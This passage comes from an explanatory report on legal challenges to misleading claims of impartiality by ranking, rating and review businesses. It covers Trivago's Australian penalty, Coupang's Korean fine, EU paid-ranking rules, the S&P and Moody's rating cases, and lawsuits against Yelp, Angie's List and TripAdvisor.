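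He found that the green type, larger font and white space around the offer made it look like the cheapest for that hotel or more attractive in some other way. A Trivago employee had written in an email that changing the fonts or colours of prices "has a significant impact on user behaviour". The company's records were consistent with this, showing that over 13 months users clicked on a green offer in about 20 million sessions, while the "More Deals" list was visible in only 4.7 million.

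Robert Slonim, a behavioural economist called by the ACCC, explained that many travellers stop at the first acceptable option because searching takes time now and any saving comes later. A crossed-out higher price makes the green offer look like a bargain, which encourages them to stop. The judge accepted this evidence, although Slonim had wrongly assumed that travellers always paid when they booked.

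Finally, the judge concluded that the advertisements and the website together had led consumers to believe that Trivago offered "an impartial, objective and transparent price comparison". He based this on the role that Trivago had claimed for itself. The presenter had said that Trivago "does the work for you", and nothing in the advertisements suggested that the booking sites were paying. Smith compared the booking sites' offers to entries in the yellow pages, but the judge doubted that many consumers would see them as advertisements. The ACCC had also alleged that a description of the site in search results contained the words "Impartial Comparison", but it did not prove this.

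This finding applies only up to 2 July 2018, because the judge had no evidence of television advertising after that date and was not satisfied that the website alone conveyed impartiality. Its slogan by then was "Find your ideal hotel and compare prices from different websites". The green offers remained misleading until the end of the period because they still looked like the cheapest or best. A page's design can imply that one offer is the best without implying that the company has no interest in the choice. Under the CFPB's withdrawn circular, which was more demanding, a tool's role could be enough to make people rely on it.

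### The small print and the "opinion" defence

From October 2017, a traveller who hovered over an icon beside "Our recommendations" on Trivago could read that the leading price depended on several factors, the last of which was "the level of compensation provided by the booking sites we cover". A later page, "Learn how trivago works", also listed the payments last. In April 2019 the company added the words "How payments to us affect ranking" beside the icon, but it did not improve the explanation itself.

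Both courts found these disclosures inadequate. Many people would never see text that appeared only when they hovered the cursor over part of the page. "Compensation" was a vague word for a fee, and the early notices did not say who received it. None of the explanations made clear how much the fee mattered or that a low bid could keep an offer off the site. The appeal judges found it hard to avoid the conclusion that Trivago "chose to use unclear language" to keep consumers from understanding this.

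Trivago had a better argument about the "More Deals" button. From December 2017 the button showed the lowest price in the hidden list, so an attentive traveller could see when the green offer was not the cheapest. But the judge thought that some travellers, perhaps many, would overlook the smaller black figure, and that others would notice it and assume the green offer had some other advantage.

On appeal, Trivago argued that it was only giving its opinion, as the label "Our recommendations" indicated. The Federal Court of Australia called this "entirely unfounded". It reasoned that users know no person picks the results of each search, so they expect an objective assessment based on what they typed in. The court was concerned with what users expect, and people plausibly trust a computed ranking more than a salesman's tip, though one could object that people at Trivago chose the weights and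 that a formula can express an opinion as well as a reviewer can. Trivago would probably have fared no better in the United States, where the FTC can challenge an opinion if the speaker misrepresents its basis.

The appeal judges also held that a court applying the Australian test need not estimate how many reasonable consumers were misled. The trial judge's references to "some, perhaps many" consumers were unnecessary, but they did not affect the result.

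### A penalty far above the profit

In April 2022 Justice Moshinsky of the Federal Court of Australia ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)*. The ACCC had asked for at least A$90 million, and Trivago had proposed no more than A$15 million.

Much of the dispute was about what Trivago had gained. Travellers clicked on about 104 million green offers, and about 57 million of these were not the cheapest for the hotel. Trivago earned about A$92 million in fees from those 57 million clicks. If the same people had clicked on the cheapest offer each time, it would have earned at least A$53 million less. The judge inferred that nearly all of them would have done so had they known, and attributed nearly all of the A$53 million to the misleading conduct.

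Trivago wanted the court to count profit instead of revenue. It kept only 3.25% of its Australian revenue as net income, so it calculated that the A$53 million had produced a profit of about A$1.7 million. The judge considered both figures relevant. But Trivago had spent about three-quarters of its revenue on advertising that brought more people to the site, so he regarded most or all of the extra revenue as a benefit to the company.

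The parties agreed on an estimate that travellers who booked through a green offer that was not the cheapest paid about A$37 million more than the cheapest offers would have cost, or about A$30 million more after allowing for cancelled bookings. Among booking sites that shared their data with Trivago, about 3% of clicks led to a booking. If that rate held across all sites, the average overpayment was a little over A$20 per booking.

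The estimate may be somewhat too high, because Trivago had no complete record of what each offer included, and some travellers may have received breakfast or free cancellation for the extra money. The judge still treated nearly all of the A$30 million as loss caused by Trivago, and noted that the company had not compensated anyone.

The judge divided the case into four periods and set a separate penalty for each, using the extra fees and the travellers' losses as guides.

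| Period | Extra fees, at least (A$ million) | Estimated loss to travellers (A$ million) | Penalty (A$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 – April 2018 | 32 | 18 | 30.6 |
| April – November 2018 | 10 | 6 | 7.1 |
| November 2018 – February 2019 | 3.1 | 1 | 2.1 |
| February – September 2019 | 8 | 4 | 4.9 |
| Whole period (rounded separately) | 53 | 30 | 44.7 |

The penalty for the first period was the highest, even in proportion to the extra fees, because the judge considered the "best price" advertising the most serious part of the conduct. The maximum penalty was lower then, at A$1.1 million per breach compared with effectively A$10 million from September 2018, but with millions of breaches the theoretical maximum was too large to be much of a guide.

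The judge reduced the penalties by 10% because Trivago had helped prepare the agreed facts. He rejected Trivago's figure of A$15 million as "an acceptable cost of doing business", pointing out that it was only half of what travellers had lost. The total he imposed was about 26 times the profit Trivago had calculated, though still less than the extra fees. The money went to the government, not to the travellers.

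He also barred Trivago for five years from presenting a green offer as the cheapest or most attractive if it was not. Like the order against LendEDU, this one did not prohibit the company from charging fees or letting them influence its rankings.

### Coupang and the operator's own goods

Whereas outsiders paid for prominence on Trivago, Coupang, South Korea's leading online retailer, allegedly manipulated its search results to favour its own brands. The Korea Fair Trade Commission, the country's competition regulator, announced a fine of 140 billion won on 13 June 2024 and referred the company to prosecutors, according to Kwon, Seok and Yeom in *Coupang fined 140 billion won for manipulating search results for private brands*. The commission raised the fine to 162.8 billion won, or about $118.5 million, in its written decision, according to MLex's *South Korea's Coupang faces record $118.5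 million fine*.

The commission accused Coupang of manipulating its search ranking to promote its own-brand products and goods it had bought for resale. It also alleged that about 2,000 employees had posted around 70,000 reviews of the own-brand products. In the commission's view, these practices misled shoppers into believing the products were superior. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Files Lawsuit Against Fair Trade Commission's Fine*, the commission ordered Coupang to stop. Coupang called the decision "anachronistic and against innovation". It said people chose its delivery service for low prices and convenience, and that the commission was ignoring the rights of "smart consumers".

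Coupang challenged the decision in the Seoul High Court in September 2024. The following month the court suspended the order for Coupang to change its practices, but not the fine. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Readily Pays 162.8 Billion Won in Penalties*, the company appeared to have paid the fine and would expect to get the money back if it won.

Coupang and the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) were still arguing the case in June 2026, according to *Coupang, KFTC clash over ranking algorithms in latest appeal hearing* (Lee, 2026). The central question was whether a shopping site's ranking should reflect the platform's business judgment or a product's objective quality. The two sides also disagreed about the meaning of a Supreme Court ruling on Naver Shopping, another Korean shopping service.

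Business judgment is a better argument for Coupang than it would have been for Trivago. Trivago had told the public that it compared other companies' prices on their behalf. Coupang sells goods itself, so shoppers have less reason to expect neutrality from it, and few feel deceived when supermarkets put their own brands at eye level. Much depends on whether shoppers see a search ranking as a product display or as an assessment of the products. The employee reviews are harder to defend as business judgment. If readers took the reviewers for ordinary customers, the problem is the same as with LendEDU's invented borrowers.

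### The EU's rule on paid ranking

The ACCC needed experts, internal emails and two rounds of litigation to establish what Trivago's page implied and why it was false. European Union law now offers a simpler way to challenge such rankings. Directive 2019/2161 added point 11a to the blacklist in Annex I of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Since May 2022, this rule has prohibited traders from providing search results in response to a consumer's online query without clearly disclosing any paid advertisement or any payment made specifically for a higher ranking.

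The payment can be indirect. The directive's introductory text gives the example of a seller that agrees to a higher commission on each sale in return for a better position. A general listing or membership fee does not count unless its purpose is to obtain a higher ranking. Trivago required a minimum bid for an offer to appear, and a higher bid improved the offer's chance of being highlighted. Charging for that better chance seems to fall well within the rule. An authority applying the rule to the same facts would have to show that the fee bought prominence and that Trivago had not clearly said so, without having to prove that the site had implied impartiality or settle whether the fee mattered more than the price.

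A related provision, Article 7(4a), covers sites where consumers search among products from different sellers. These sites must explain the main factors that determine their rankings and the relative importance of those factors, but they do not have to reveal their algorithms. Trivago's explanations would probably have failed this requirement too, because they listed the fee last and did not indicate how much it affected the ranking.

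Point 11a only requires disclosure. A site that clearly labels its top result as paid complies, even if that result is the worst offer on the page. The rule also does not fit a retailer that promotes its own goods, since no other seller has paid for the position. A European authority acting against conduct like Coupang's would have to show that the ranking misled consumers under the directive's general provisions, or rely on the Digital Markets Act, which forbids the largest platforms from favouring their own products in rankings.

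## Standard & Poor's and the defence that nobody believed its promises

LendEDU and Trivago kept the public from understanding that the companies they ranked were paying them. Credit rating agencies, by contrast, openly acknowledged that the sellers of bonds paid for the ratings, but promised that the money did not affect the result. In 2013, the US government sued Standard & Poor's (S&P), the largest American agency, over that promise. S&P argued that no reasonable investor would have relied on it.

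### How sellers of bonds pay for their own ratings

A credit rating is an agency's estimate of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. S&P's grades run from AAA down to D, and a better grade lets the borrower pay less interest. Investors used to fund the agencies by subscribing to their ratings, but now the issuer, the company or bank that sells the debt, usually pays. *In re Standard & Poor's Rating Agency Litigation* (Furman, 2014) describes the pressure that state governments said this creates. S&P, Moody's and Fitch issued 96% of all ratings in 2012, and an issuer that disliked one agency's rating could try the other two, a practice known as ratings shopping.

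The conflict was sharpest for bonds built from mortgages. To create residential mortgage-backed securities (RMBS), a bank pools thousands of home loans and sells claims on the repayments. It divides the claims into layers, so that the lowest layer absorbs the first losses and the top layer can earn an AAA rating. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) repeats the process with a pool of bonds, which may be RMBS.

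The agency's model mattered so much to the bank because it determined how many AAA bonds the bank could sell. Suppose a bank holds $100 million of mortgages. If one agency's model requires a 20% cushion against losses for a AAA rating, the bank can sell $80 million of AAA bonds. If a rival's model requires only 15%, the bank can sell $85 million, so it will probably hire the rival.

Moody's shareholders described similar incentives in their own lawsuit, as Kram summarised in *In re Moody's Corporation Securities Litigation*. They alleged that fees for these products were three times those for corporate bonds of similar size and came from a small group of repeat customers. Issuers paid a nominal amount for a preliminary rating and the full fee only if they chose to publish it. An agency could therefore do most of the work and earn almost nothing if the issuer disliked the rating.

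### What S&P promised between 2004 and 2007

S&P published a Code of Practices and Procedures in September 2004 and issued similar versions in 2005 and 2007. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which S&P later accepted, reproduces the main passages. In the softer passages, S&P described its mission as providing "high-quality, objective, independent, and rigorous analytical information" and wrote that it "endeavors to avoid conflicts of interest".

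Other statements were much firmer. S&P wrote that the fee it received from an issuer "must not be a factor" when it chose whom to rate or analysed the debt, and that ratings "shall not be affected by an existing or a potential business relationship".

The company gave further assurances on its website. A November 2005 policy forbade employees to try to influence an analyst by mentioning S&P's commercial relationship with anyone. In February 2006 S&P called it "a central tenet" that issuers' fees did not influence its decisions, and reported that since 2004 it had more formally separated its commercial staff from its analysts.

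### A federal fraud case and the states' consumer protection cases

The Department of Justice sued S&P and its parent company, McGraw-Hill, on 4 February 2013. It alleged that S&P's promises of objectivity were false because S&P had weakened and delayed updates to its rating models between 2004 and 2007 for fear of losing market share. It also alleged that some of the ratings themselves were false, because from March to October 2007 S&P issued inflated ratings on hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of CDOs although it knew that the mortgage bonds behind them were failing.

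This was a fraud case, although the Justice Department's Consumer Protection Branch handled it, according to Mondaq's *Justice Department Brandishes Rarely Used Weapon*. The department used the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act (FIRREA), a banking statute that Congress passed in 1989 after the savings and loan crisis. FIRREA allows civil penalties for certain crimes, including mail and wire fraud that affects federally insured banks. The government has to prove the fraud only on the balance of probabilities and has ten years to sue, according to vLex. The penalty can be as large as the losses, and the department had identified more than $5 billion of losses at insured institutions. But the department had to prove a scheme to defraud, which Section 5 of the FTC Act does not require.

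The states mostly relied on their consumer protection statutes. Connecticut sued S&P in 2010, Mississippi in 2011 and Illinois in 2012, and most of the others filed on 5 February 2013, the day after the federal suit. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Treble Damages, Civil Penalties and Permanent Injunction* (2013) combined claims under the state's consumer statutes with a claim under its False Claims Act.

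Sixteen states and the District of Columbia had their cases before Furman. He noted that they challenged only what S&P had told the public about its integrity, independence and objectivity, not individual ratings or the practice of charging issuers. This was a sensible choice, because a 2006 federal law lets states sue a rating agency for fraud or deceit but bars them from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. A state could therefore object if S&P misdescribed how it chose a model, even though it could not order S&P to use a stricter one.

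S&P wanted the cases in federal court. Furman sent them back to the state courts in June 2014, reasoning that the claims arose under state law alone. He did not decide whether S&P had deceived anyone.

### The case for calling the promises puffery

In April 2013 S&P asked Judge David Carter of the federal court in Santa Ana, California, to dismiss the federal suit. It argued that its statements about independence were puffery, the kind of sales talk that no reasonable buyer relies on. The ABA Journal's *Credit-ratings firm seeks dismissal of US suit* reports that S&P called the statements too general and vague to support a fraud claim. S&P also described the emails the government cited as "isolated snippets" of a robust internal debate.

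The argument had some merit. Only a few months earlier, a federal appeals court had ruled that very similar statements by S&P's parent were puffery. The audience was also sophisticated. According to Carrier Management, S&P pointed out that the supposed victims included Bank of America and Citigroup, which had created and sold such CDOs themselves, so the government was accusing it of deceiving banks "about the likely performance of their own products". The American Bankruptcy Institute's *S&P Raises Puffery Defense Against U.S. Ratings Case* reports that S&P's lawyer, John Keker, added at the July hearing that generic statements about the company's aspirations were not material to the banks.

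S&P could also argue that investors could see its conflict of interest. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates rating agencies, had reasoned in 2007 that if agencies disclosed who paid them, users could judge how far the payment influenced the ratings. On this argument, an investor who knows that the issuer pays will discount any assurance that the payment is irrelevant.

This last point is the strongest, but it proves less than S&P needed. Investors can know about a conflict of interest without knowing whether it changed a particular result, and S&P's code addressed that uncertainty. A more obvious conflict also gave investors more reason to care whether S&P controlled it.

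S&P also argued that other agencies had given the same securities identical ratings. In its public reply to the suit, Standard & Poor's (2013) complained that the department was suing it for failing to predict a housing collapse that virtually everyone had missed. These are reasonable arguments that the ratings were honest mistakes, but they do little to defend the promise of independence, especially as S&P's rivals also took fees from issuers.

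According to Karmasek (2013), the Justice Department replied that investors, regulators and legislators would be surprised to learn that S&P's assurances deserved no more weight than an infomercial seller's boast about his knife.

### Judge Carter's answer

Carter refused to dismiss the case on 16 July 2013. He called S&P's position "deeply and unavoidably troubling", because it meant that investors, issuers, regulators and legislators should not have relied on any of its public statements about objective ratings. His main reason, quoted in Legal Newsline's *Federal judge gives DOJ's lawsuit against S&P the green light*, was that he could not treat "all of these 'shalls' and 'must nots'" as vague goals for the future, because they were "specific assertions of current and ongoing policies".

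He also said S&P's statements appeared "designed to induce reliance", a passage that Quinn Emanuel's *November 2013 Securities Litigation Update* (2013) highlights. *S&P Loses the First Round Against the DOJ* (Posner, 2013) notes that S&P had filed its code with the SEC and used it before Congress. A company that shows regulators a document as evidence of its safeguards cannot easily argue later that nobody should have taken the document seriously.

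Carter then asked whether S&P was saying that its ratings added "absolutely zero material value as a predictor of creditworthiness", if no investor believed in its objectivity and every bank had the same information and models. Carrier Management reports that an S&P spokeswoman responded to the ruling by insisting that the company's ratings "were and are independent". A defendant may argue both that a statement was true and that nobody relied on it, but S&P could hardly tell its customers that nobody relied on its claims of objectivity.

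S&P also argued that the investors it had allegedly deceived were not the people who paid it. Carter answered that issuers routinely passed the cost of ratings on to investors, who therefore paid S&P indirectly.

At this stage a judge has to assume that the government's allegations are true. Carter decided only that the promises were specific enough to be fraudulent if S&P had knowingly broken them. He did not decide whether S&P had done so.

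### Why other judges called similar words puffery

S&P relied on a December 2012 ruling, *Boca Raton Firefighters & Police Pension Fund v. Bahash*. A Florida pension fund had sued on behalf of people who bought McGraw-Hill shares between 2004 and 2008. It claimed the company had praised S&P's integrity while knowing its rating method was "basically a sham". The federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of the case.

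The judges defined puffery as statements "too general to cause a reasonable investor to rely upon them". Their examples came from calls with financial analysts. In October 2004 a McGraw-Hill representative said that the new code "underscores our own dedication towards transparent and independent decision-making process". In July 2006 the company's chief executive credited S&P's success to its "integrity, reliability and credibility". The fund replied that these remarks concerned a particular service, not the company's general character. The judges thought this made no difference, because generic and indefinite statements are puffery however narrow their subject.

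Kram had reached the opposite conclusion about Moody's in 2009, in a trial court under the same appeals court. Moody's had also called its statements vague and impossible to verify. Kram disagreed because Moody's had not only proclaimed its independence but also "listed verifiable actions it was taking to ensure its independence". Its code stated, for example, that only factors relevant to the credit assessment would influence a rating. Moody's had repeated the message in two annual reports and in SEC filings, and had called the market's trust one of the "raw materials" of its business.

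| Decision | Who had supposedly relied on the statements | Statements the judge stressed | Puffery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kram, 2009 | Buyers of Moody's shares | Rules in Moody's code, and assurances repeated in reports and filings | No |
| *Boca Raton Firefighters & Police Pension Fund v. Bahash*, 2012 | Buyers of McGraw-Hill's shares | Remarks about integrity and independence on calls with analysts | Yes |
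| Carter, 2013 | Investors in the securities S&P rated | "Shalls" and "must nots" in S&P's published policies | No |

How specific the statements were explains most of the disagreement. An outsider cannot easily disprove "dedication" to independence, because it is an attitude, but an email can show that a company broke a rule against letting the issuer's fee enter the analysis. The appeals judges quoted none of the firm rules in S&P's code, although one of the remarks they called puffery was about that code. Another New York judge, Paul Crotty, later read their decision as depending on specificity when he refused to extend it to claims against Goldman Sachs. According to Steptoe's *Three New Second Circuit Opinions on Puffery Do Not Merit Reconsideration*, he described the statements in that case and two similar ones as "too open-ended, indefinite, or subjective".

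Written procedures matter because a company that publishes rules for staying independent has told readers what it means by "independent". Repetition is weaker evidence because it doesn't make a vague claim more specific. But it helps to show that the seller thought the claim would persuade people, and Kram used it to show how central independence was to what Moody's sold.

The audience matters too. An investor who buys a bond because of its rating depends directly on the rater's honesty, while a shareholder in the agency's parent also cares about profits, which lax ratings may increase for years. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the plaintiffs in Kram's case were also shareholders. She gave a good reason why shareholders would not ignore such statements. An agency's business depends on its reputation for independence, so losing that reputation would hurt its shares.

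The appeals court's ruling also carries less weight because it was an unpublished summary order and the judges gave a second reason for dismissing the case, that the fund had not shown that executives meant to deceive anyone. The judges criticised the fund's 280-page complaint for leaving the trial judge to search long quotations for the false statements. A better complaint built around the firm rules might have fared differently.

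The fund tried to reopen its case using the federal government's allegations, but a court refused in September 2013, according to S&P's lawyers in Cahill's *SDNY Denies Attempt to Revive Dismissed Securities Claims Against McGraw-Hill* (2013). The fund then asked the Supreme Court whether a "verifiably false factual statement" about something obviously important to a company could still be puffery. Senator Richard Blumenthal filed a supporting brief that contrasted the appeals court's ruling with Carter's (Blumenthal, 2015). The Supreme Court left the question open by declining to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Boca Raton Firefighters & Police Pension Fund v. Bahash* (2015).

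Plaintiffs who got past the puffery defence could still lose. Moody's won its shareholder case, *In re Moody's Corporation Securities Litigation*, without a trial in August 2013 (Daniels, 2013). A decade later, Cahill (2023) announced that a judge had dismissed one of the last investor suits over pre-crisis ratings, because two retailers had not adequately pleaded fraud or negligent misrepresentation. These plaintiffs had to meet demanding rules for private claims, which do not bind a state attorney general enforcing a consumer statute.

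### Is a rating a protected opinion?

S&P's second defence concerned the ratings themselves. An AAA grade is a prediction, and rating agencies have long argued that the First Amendment protects their predictions as opinions on matters of public interest. (A similar question arises about the answers of AI systems.) Courts often accepted the agencies' argument, but Crowell & Moring's *Ratings Agencies May be Held Liable for Fraud for Misleading Ratings* (2009) describes a case from that year in which a New York judge let investors sue Moody's and S&P over their ratings of notes that Morgan Stanley had arranged. The agencies had given those ratings only to a select group of investors.

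Even without constitutional protection, an opinion is hard to attack as false. Courts had generally required proof that the agency did not "genuinely believe" its rating, as Quinn Emanuel notes. S&P argued that because the government had never stated the true risk of the CDOs, it had not shown that the ratings were wrong or that S&P disbelieved them. Carter thought the government had alleged enough, because if S&P knew that the mortgage bonds inside the CDOs were deteriorating and that this should lower the ratings, it could not honestly leave them unchanged.

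A company's statement about how it forms its opinions is separate from the opinions themselves. If S&P had rated a bond AAA to please a bank, and the bond had then paid in full, the prediction would have come true, but the promise that business relationships did not affect ratings would have been false. Honest analysts can also make terrible predictions. Investigators can test the promise by reading emails and comparing versions of a model, without deciding what the right rating was. The FTC draws the same distinction when it reserves the right to challenge an opinion whose speaker misrepresents its basis.

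Carter went further and accepted the government's theory that business considerations had "infected the entire rating process", so that none of S&P's ratings was the "objective assessment of creditworthiness" it was supposed to be. On this view, the word "rating" implies objectivity even where the agency makes no express promise of it. That resembles the Australian judge's view of Trivago's comparisons, but it may be too broad. Delaying one improvement to a model for commercial reasons does not necessarily make every rating from that model dishonest.

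### What S&P acknowledged in 2015

The case never reached trial because S&P settled in February 2015, agreeing to pay $1.375 billion to the federal government, 19 states and the District of Columbia. It also agreed to an account of its conduct, which reveals much more about its models than the arguments over puffery do.

In 2004 S&P was updating CDO Evaluator, one of the models it used to rate CDOs. The head of its global CDO group wanted the update to have little effect on a part of the business that rated riskier deals, and to raise the grades of safer deals by two or three notches so that S&P would gain market share. He objected to a senior analyst's proposals because he believed they would lose S&P business. He also had staff test an alternative table of default rates with customers, a decision he described as based partly on business considerations. S&P did not adopt that table.

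The next year S&P showed a new version of the model to investment banks before releasing it. One bank objected that the existing version gave better results than Moody's or Fitch for certain pools of low-rated assets, and that S&P would lose this advantage. On 20 July 2005 a manager reported that S&P had "toned down and slowed down" the release while it looked for ways to deal with such results. A customer's preference had therefore affected when a rating tool came into use, which fairly directly contradicts S&P's promise about business relationships.

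The account of 2007 is more mixed. On 7 February, the staff who monitored existing mortgage bonds recommended a public warning about parts of about 30 deals. They planned further action once S&P had "discussed and understood" the effect on its business. Five days later, a committee that included people who rated new bonds approved warnings for only 11. The head of the monitoring group wrote that she was "fine with where we are", but several colleagues said she regularly complained that executives were blocking downgrades to protect the business.

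S&P's analysts kept reporting that they expected many downgrades, but the company did not put 612 classes of mortgage bonds on watch until 10 July. Until then it kept rating CDOs that depended heavily on such bonds, without changing its criteria to allow for those downgrades.

The two sides described the settlement differently. An official said in the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and State Partners Secure $1.375 Billion Settlement with S&P* that S&P had admitted "allowing the pursuit of profits to bias its ratings". McGraw-Hill, by then renamed McGraw Hill Financial, stressed that the settlement contained no findings against it, according to National Mortgage Professional's *S&P Announces $1.37 Billion Settlement With U.S. Justice Department* (2015). The agreed facts support the government on the models but are less conclusive about individual ratings, because they do not identify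 one that an analyst changed in return for a fee.

Half of the money was a federal penalty under FIRREA. Most of the rest went to the states, in amounts from about $21.5 million to California's $210 million. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* expressly covers S&P's statements about its objectivity, independence and "lack of influence from business concerns". S&P withdrew its claim that the government had sued in revenge for S&P's 2011 downgrade of the United States' credit rating.

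S&P promised the states that it would obey their consumer protection statutes. The agreement called for each state, but not the District of Columbia, to have this promise entered in a court judgment. An attorney general who thought S&P had made another misleading claim of independence could therefore go back to that court to enforce the judgment. For five years, S&P also had to discuss any such concern in good faith.

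### Moody's settlement and later enforcement

In January 2017, Moody's agreed to pay almost $864 million to the federal government and a group of states. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with Moody's also covers the company's statements about objectivity and independence, and Moody's acknowledged an agreed set of facts. Like the S&P settlement, it produced no ruling on whether such statements are puffery.

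The SEC also regulates the independence of ratings. Rules it adopted in August 2014 require an agency to attach a statement to each rating attesting that other business activities did not influence the rating. An agency that signs such a statement would have difficulty dismissing it as sales talk. In November 2022 S&P paid $20 million to settle SEC charges that its commercial staff had pressed analysts over the rating of a mortgage security in 2017. The SEC brought that case under its conflict-of-interest rules, which did not require it to prove that anybody had relied on a promise.

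A second $20 million penalty, in September 2024, concerned record-keeping. The SEC had investigated several rating agencies over "off-channel" communications, which are business messages that staff send outside approved systems. S&P admitted the facts in the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*. Internal emails supplied much of the evidence against both S&P and LendEDU, so missing messages would make a claim of objectivity much harder to test, although the order itself did not concern objectivity. In its statement on the settlement, S&P Global Ratings (2024) reaffirmed its commitment to "high-quality independent credit ratings".

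## Review platforms and the promise of unbiased reviews

Unlike Standard & Poor's, which sold its own opinions, review platforms publish the opinions of strangers, so their promises concern how they choose which reviews to show and what they do about fake ones. American law gives these sites wide protection for the reviews themselves but much less for their own advertising about them, as a long lawsuit against Yelp showed.

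### Yelp's filter and the lawsuit over how Yelp described it

Yelp publishes customers' reviews of restaurants, shops and other local businesses, and sells advertising to those businesses. It uses software to select the reviews that appear on a business's main page, based on signals such as how active the reviewer has been. The other reviews go to a separate page and do not count towards the business's star rating. Yelp keeps the details of the software secret to make it harder to manipulate.

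The software can only estimate which reviews are genuine, because it cannot verify whether a reviewer ever visited the restaurant. An honest customer who joins Yelp to complain about one bad meal may look exactly like a rival with a new account. A filter strict enough to catch most of the rivals will also hide some honest customers' reviews.

According to internetcases' *Lawsuit against Yelp over how it marketed its review filters*, Yelp said that its filter displayed the reviews "that are the most trustworthy and from the most established sources". Law Street Media's *Yelp Secures Victory in California Court of Appeals Advertising Case* divides the disputed statements into claims that filtering left reviews that were "trusted", "unbiased" and "accurate", and claims that the filter suppressed only a small portion of "suspicious" reviews.

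James Demetriades, who ran restaurants in Mammoth Lakes, California, sued in May 2012 under the state's unfair competition and false advertising laws. According to Proskauer's *Website Marketing Statements the Achilles' Heel to CDA Protection* (2014), he alleged that the filter hid a substantial share of trustworthy reviews and favoured the "most entertaining" ones regardless of who wrote them. He wanted an injunction against the advertising and did not ask the court to change the filter.

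In *Demetriades v. Yelp, Inc* (Johnson, 2014), the California Court of Appeal reversed a trial judge's dismissal of the case under the state's anti-SLAPP statute, which lets courts quickly dismiss lawsuits meant to suppress speech on public matters. The court applied the statute's exemption for commercial speech to Yelp's statements about the accuracy and efficacy of its filter. Yelp was describing the quality of its own product to attract users, and through them advertisers.

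Yelp also relied on the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The court answered that Demetriades wanted to hold Yelp liable "for its own statements regarding the accuracy of its filter" (quoted in *Yelp statements about its filters not protected by anti-SLAPP law or CDA*, 2014), not for anything a reviewer had written.

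The court also rejected the idea that the statements were too vague to matter, calling them "specific and detailed statements intended to induce reliance", according to *Does Yelp Have The 'Most Trusted Reviews'?* on Eric Goldman's blog. Judge Carter had given much the same reason a year earlier for refusing to treat S&P's code as puffery. The California Supreme Court declined to review the Yelp ruling in November 2014, as Proskauer's *California Supreme Court Denies Review of Ruling* (2014) reports.

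The ruling let the case continue without deciding whether Yelp's statements were false, and Yelp then won at trial. *Yelp Finally Defeats a False Advertising Lawsuit Over Its Review Functionality* (2020), also on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the trial court's finding that the filter had suppressed about 25% of reviews. The evidence did not settle whether a quarter was a "small portion". The court also held that Demetriades had not disproved Yelp's claim that it was always working to give consumers the most trustworthy and unbiased reviews. It found that Yelp had not intended to deceive anyone, and contrasted the company with a seller who knows that a supposed diabetes cure does not work. Yelp won again on appeal, according to Law Street Media.

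The second of these findings depends on how one reads the promise. If Yelp promised only to keep working towards unbiased reviews, a plaintiff must show that it was not really trying, which is very difficult. If it promised that the reviews on the page were the most trustworthy ones, a plaintiff could test the claim by sampling hidden and visible reviews and checking who wrote them. Many readers would probably take "unbiased reviews" the second way.

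The FTC might have had an easier case under Section 5, which requires no proof of intent. It could have asked what evidence Yelp had for its claims, and argued that a significant minority of readers would not consider one in four reviews a small portion.

### Why the extortion case against Yelp failed

Six weeks after the *Demetriades* ruling, Yelp won a different case in the federal appeals court in San Francisco. Boris Levitt, who owned a furniture restoration business, and other small business owners accused Yelp of extorting advertising payments. They alleged that it manipulated reviews to hurt businesses that did not advertise and wrote some negative reviews itself.

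The judges upheld the dismissal of the case. According to Justia's *Levitt v. Yelp! Inc* (2014), they reasoned that even if Yelp had manipulated the reviews, this was not a wrongful use of economic fear. Extortion generally requires a threat to take something the victim has a right to keep. A restaurant has no right to favourable reviews on another company's website, so Yelp could lawfully charge for the benefit of having them posted. The judges also found too few facts to make it plausible that Yelp had written the negative reviews. Bloomberg Law's *Claims Alleging Yelp Manipulated Reviews Dismissed* (2014) notes that Judge Marsha Berzon applied the Hobbs Act, the federal extortion law, and found nothing wrongful in a threat of purely economic harm.

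Levitt's original complaint had also accused Yelp of misrepresentation, according to the Digital Media Law Project, but the appeal mainly concerned extortion. The ruling therefore does not mean that a platform may sell better ratings while telling consumers that its ratings are neutral. The business owners were also poorly placed to claim deception. By their own account, Yelp's sales staff had made the supposed bargain fairly clear to them, so any deception would have affected the diners who read the reviews.

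### Angie's List and members who paid for unfiltered rankings

Angie's List rated plumbers, dentists, mechanics and other local services, and charged consumers for membership. In March 2015 Janell Moore, a member who had relied on the site, sued the company in federal court in Pennsylvania.

According to Truth in Advertising's *Angie's List Reviews and Ratings*, Moore alleged that Angie's List promised members unfiltered reviews and search rankings, and assured them that service providers could not influence ratings. Moore alleged that providers could pay "advertising fees" to appear higher in search results, suppress negative reviews and make sure that positive ones appeared. The claims included breach of contract, fraud and violation of Pennsylvania's consumer protection law (Jorstad, 2015).

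This promise was much easier to test than Yelp's because contracts and ranking code would show whether payment raised a plumber's ranking. Moore had also paid for her membership, so she could point to a financial loss, which users of a free site often cannot do. In August 2015, a judge let her contract and unfair-practices claims proceed, Law360 reported.

Angie's List settled before any court tested the evidence. It denied manipulating its results and agreed to pay $1.4 million without admitting wrongdoing, according to the IBJ, an Indianapolis business newspaper. Moore's lawyers filed *Plaintiff's Unopposed Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* in June 2016. The settlement covered everyone in the United States who had been a paying member between March 2009 and July 2016. They could claim small cash payments or up to four months of free membership, according to Top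 Class Actions' *Angie's List Search Manipulation Class Action Settlement*. The court gave final approval in December 2016.

### TripAdvisor's "true and authentic" reviews

The Italian Competition Authority (AGCM) enforces consumer law as well as competition law. Its findings about two review platforms are unusually detailed, partly because it can search a company's offices and fine it without first going to court.

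The first case concerned the travel site TripAdvisor. On its Italian pages, the company told visitors that they could find many "true and authentic" reviews that they could trust, and promised reliable advice from "real travellers". In December 2014 AGCM (2014) found these statements misleading and fined the company €500,000.

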